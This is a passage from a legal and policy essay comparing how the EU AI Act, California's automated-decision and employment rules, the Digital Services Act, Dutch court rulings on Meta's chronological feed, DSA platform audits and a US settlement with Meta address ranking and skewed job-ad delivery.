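The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which depends partly on how the company presents it. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a system offered for a wide range of uses can be high-risk if its maker doesn't clearly exclude the risky ones, and a standard contract clause isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. Meta has a separate category for US job ads, so even if it described its software as a general advertising system rather than a recruitment tool, it would struggle to claim that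 it never meant the software to deliver those ads.

Companies that make high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them that July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for job ads and the other uses on this list, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, so there may be disputes about which updates to an ad system are significant.

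The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only of a decision that significantly affects them, so the woman's individual claim has the same problem as under Article 22. The bias checks are more useful to her because they don't depend on her making a claim. The guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not bind a court.

### California's two answers

California has two sets of rules on automated decisions, and they treat job ads in opposite ways.

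Businesses must comply with the state privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a "significant decision", such as whether to give someone an employment opportunity. People can get notice beforehand, an explanation afterwards and, in many cases, a way to opt out. But the rules exclude "advertising to a consumer" from significant decisions, so they cover software that rejects a woman's job application but not software that never shows her the job ad. An earlier draft covered behavioural advertising, but the regulator dropped that provision after businesses objected.

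California's employment discrimination rules, which took effect in October 2025, cover a system that makes or "facilitates" a decision about an employment benefit. Their examples include directing job ads to targeted groups. An employer and any agent that recruits on its behalf can be liable if such a system discriminates. *Mobley v. Workday* raises much the same question as whether Meta becomes the employer's agent by delivering its ads. The rules don't entitle the woman to notice or an explanation, so she would still need someone else to discover the skew.

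### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates ranking whether or not it counts as a decision. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give an author reasons when it restricts a post for being illegal or breaking the platform's rules. The article expressly lists "demotion" as a restriction. The platform must describe the facts, say whether it used automated tools, and explain how to challenge the restriction. If the author complains, the platform can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. The platform doesn't have to give this notice when a post ranks low because its software predicts little interest.

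In July 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken Article 17 by limiting the visibility of an account belonging to Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without giving proper reasons. In a parallel case, the court also treated the restriction as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. A court can therefore treat a demotion as a decision, at least when a platform restricts a particular person who depends on the account for work. But Article 17 doesn't protect the woman who missed the job ad, because she hasn't posted anything.

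Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. If a platform offers a choice of rankings, the control must be "directly and easily accessible". Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. These articles can change which posts the woman sees, but Meta's ad auction still predicts what she will click on even if she switches her posts to chronological order.

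The DSA has separate rules for ads. Platforms must tell users why they are seeing each ad, but this doesn't help people who aren't shown it. Platforms also can't target ads by profiling people with sensitive data, which includes their race, health and politics but not their sex.

Articles 34 and 35 address her problem more directly. The largest platforms must assess their services' risks every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These include risks to fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, and the DSA lists recommender and advertising systems as possible causes. If Facebook shows mechanics' jobs mostly to men, Meta should look for that skew and deal with it before anyone complains. But the company assesses itself, the DSA sets no threshold for unacceptable skew, and the woman gets no individual remedy.

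Article 40 gives approved researchers access to internal data they need to study these risks. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the article neither mentions nor excludes source code, and that regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender system works. For job ads, researchers might ask for the list of eligible people and the outcome of each auction, data that outside auditors have never had.

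### The chronological feed that kept switching off

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over the feed that Article 38 requires. Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that Meta's chronological feed was hard to find, and that the app returned users who chose it to the profiled feed whenever they closed the app.

On 2 October 2025, a few weeks before a Dutch parliamentary election, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta. It held that a user who opts out of profiling doesn't opt back in by moving to another part of the app, and that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue". The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice last for users in the Netherlands, or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

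Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* describes what followed. Meta had argued that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. If the court had accepted both arguments, Meta would never have had to make the changes. The company got an extension to 31 December, long after the vote, and made the changes on 6 January 2026. About 4% of users still couldn't see them in mid-March, which Meta blamed on bugs.

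Meta appealed, but the day before the hearing it withdrew every objection except procedural ones, mainly that the case had never been urgent. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

The group won by showing that a control didn't work as the DSA requires. It didn't have to prove that the profiled feed had harmed anyone, which makes the duty much easier to enforce than a ban on discrimination. But the ruling also did less, because it left the profiled feed unchanged for everyone who doesn't switch. Fabbri asks whether people will use the extra control, and many probably won't.

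### What regulators and auditors have checked

The European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. The fine covered three breaches: a paid checkmark that could mislead users about whether an account was authentic, a public library of ads that was hard to use and left out required information, and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. None of the breaches concerned which posts X's ranking favours.

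A working ad library could still help someone find skewed job ads, but only to a limited extent, because the DSA doesn't clearly require platforms to report how many men and women saw an ad aimed at everyone.

The Commission's investigations have since come closer to addressing ranking directly. Bekavac and Mayer note that it is investigating the risks of Grok, which X uses to label posts. Fabbri reports that in July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta hadn't properly assessed how features such as highly personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use. That finding concerns users' wellbeing, and the Commission doesn't yet seem to have penalised any platform for a skew in who sees what.

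The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the public versions of the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and found little technical testing in them. The accounting firms EY and KPMG had followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommender system may keep learning and change within days.

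To assess compliance with Article 27, YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the settings. They concluded that the settings had an influence but didn't report how much. TikTok's auditors wrote that they couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether its settings had worked throughout the period, and they gave TikTok a negative conclusion. The other platforms passed, although their auditors faced similar difficulties. If admitting a gap in the evidence leads to a worse result, platforms have a reason to prefer less thorough auditors.

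EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. Both found that the control for choosing a feed was directly and easily accessible, which repeats the legal test almost word for word. The Amsterdam court later found that it wasn't in several parts of both apps. The audits covered the period up to June 2024, so Meta may have changed the design before the court ruled, but the conflicting findings give little reason to rely on the audits.

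The auditors' review of ads was no better. To check whether anyone was using sensitive data to target ads on Meta, they noted that contracts made someone other than Meta responsible for the data in an advertiser's campaign. Those contracts couldn't show whether Meta's own delivery software had inferred a user's race.

Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors use test accounts. This would improve the audits, and a platform can exempt its official auditors from the bot detection that blocks outsiders. However, the researchers couldn't read the confidential parts of the audits, which may describe more thorough tests, and later audits may be better.

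### A feed option for American teenagers

US federal law has no equivalent of Article 38, but a settlement has created something similar for children. On 26 August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit in which states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must give users under 18 the option of a non-personalised feed. An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the states.

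A federal judge entered the agreement the same day, giving Meta six months to change its products, according to *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (Rijo, 2026). Meta denies any liability. Teenagers have to opt in to the new feed, but the daily time limit applies unless a parent lifts it. The announced terms don't address who sees job ads.

### Which duties each rule imposes

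Every rule here makes some company answerable. They differ a good deal on the other duties that come with an explicit decision.

| Rule | Reasons | Check for discrimination | Way to contest | Woman never shown the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | On request | Not expressly | Human review | Covered only if the effect on her is significant |
| AI Act, high-risk list | Only for significant decisions | Required | Complaint to a regulator | Probably covered from December 2027 |
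| California privacy rules | On request | Limited | Opt-out or appeal | Not covered |
| California employment rules | None | Not required, but can help an employer's defence | Discrimination claim | Possibly covered |
| DSA, Article 17 | Sent to the author | None | Complaint to the platform | Not covered |
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | General parameters only | None | Switching feeds | Little help |
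| DSA, Articles 34, 35 and 40 | None | By the platform, with access for researchers | None | Covered as part of a group |

The rules that give individuals the most rights help the woman least, because she cannot use them unless she knows about the omission. Duties that the company must carry out without hearing from her help her more. The author of a demoted post is in a better position because Article 17 requires the platform to tell them about the demotion.

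### Cost, gaming and secrecy

Companies object that these duties are expensive, and the EU took this seriously enough to delay its high-risk rules by 16 months. But companies' estimates should be checked. Meta told the Amsterdam court that it needed at least six months to fix its feed settings, and it did most of the work in about three. Correcting skewed ad delivery differs from a one-time fix because it can make people more expensive to reach for as long as the ads run, and none of these rules specifies who pays the extra cost.

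People may also game a ranking once they know how it works. A spammer who learns that replies count for a lot can buy replies. The DSA partly allows for this by requiring platforms to disclose only the main parameters, not exact weights, and by exempting them from sending reasons to people who post deceptive commercial content in bulk. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because a spammer with a thousand accounts can work out by trial and error what gets demoted, which an ordinary author with one account can't do.

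Companies also object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025, in a case about a customer who couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the company had used their data, and that a formula would not be enough. If the company believes the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer can see. The objection is even weaker for skewed ads, because a count of the men and women who saw each job ad would reveal the skew without revealing anything about how Meta's model makes its predictions.

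### Government influence over speech

The most serious objection is that power over ranking gives a government power over speech. Articles 34 and 35 also cover risks to "civic discourse", a phrase broad enough that a regulator who disliked a platform's politics could call its feed a risk and press the company to change it. The company might give in without a formal order and without users knowing.

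The US settlement raises the same worry. Calvert (2026) reports in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that some critics say parts of it would violate the First Amendment if a law required them. Meta sued in November 2025 to block California's restrictions on personalised feeds (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2025), but nine months later it agreed to offer teenagers a feed without personalisation. A company facing a huge claim for damages may accept terms that a legislature could not impose, so a settlement is weak evidence that a law could require the same terms.

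The objection is much weaker against a duty to give reasons or to offer a second feed. A regulator doesn't need an opinion about the posts to check whether a setting persists after the user closes the app. Chronological order has its own biases, but users can choose it or leave it. Risk assessment requires the regulator to judge the results of a ranking, and there is no agreed right result for political posts. Job ads at least have a workable starting point, which is the make-up of the eligible audience.
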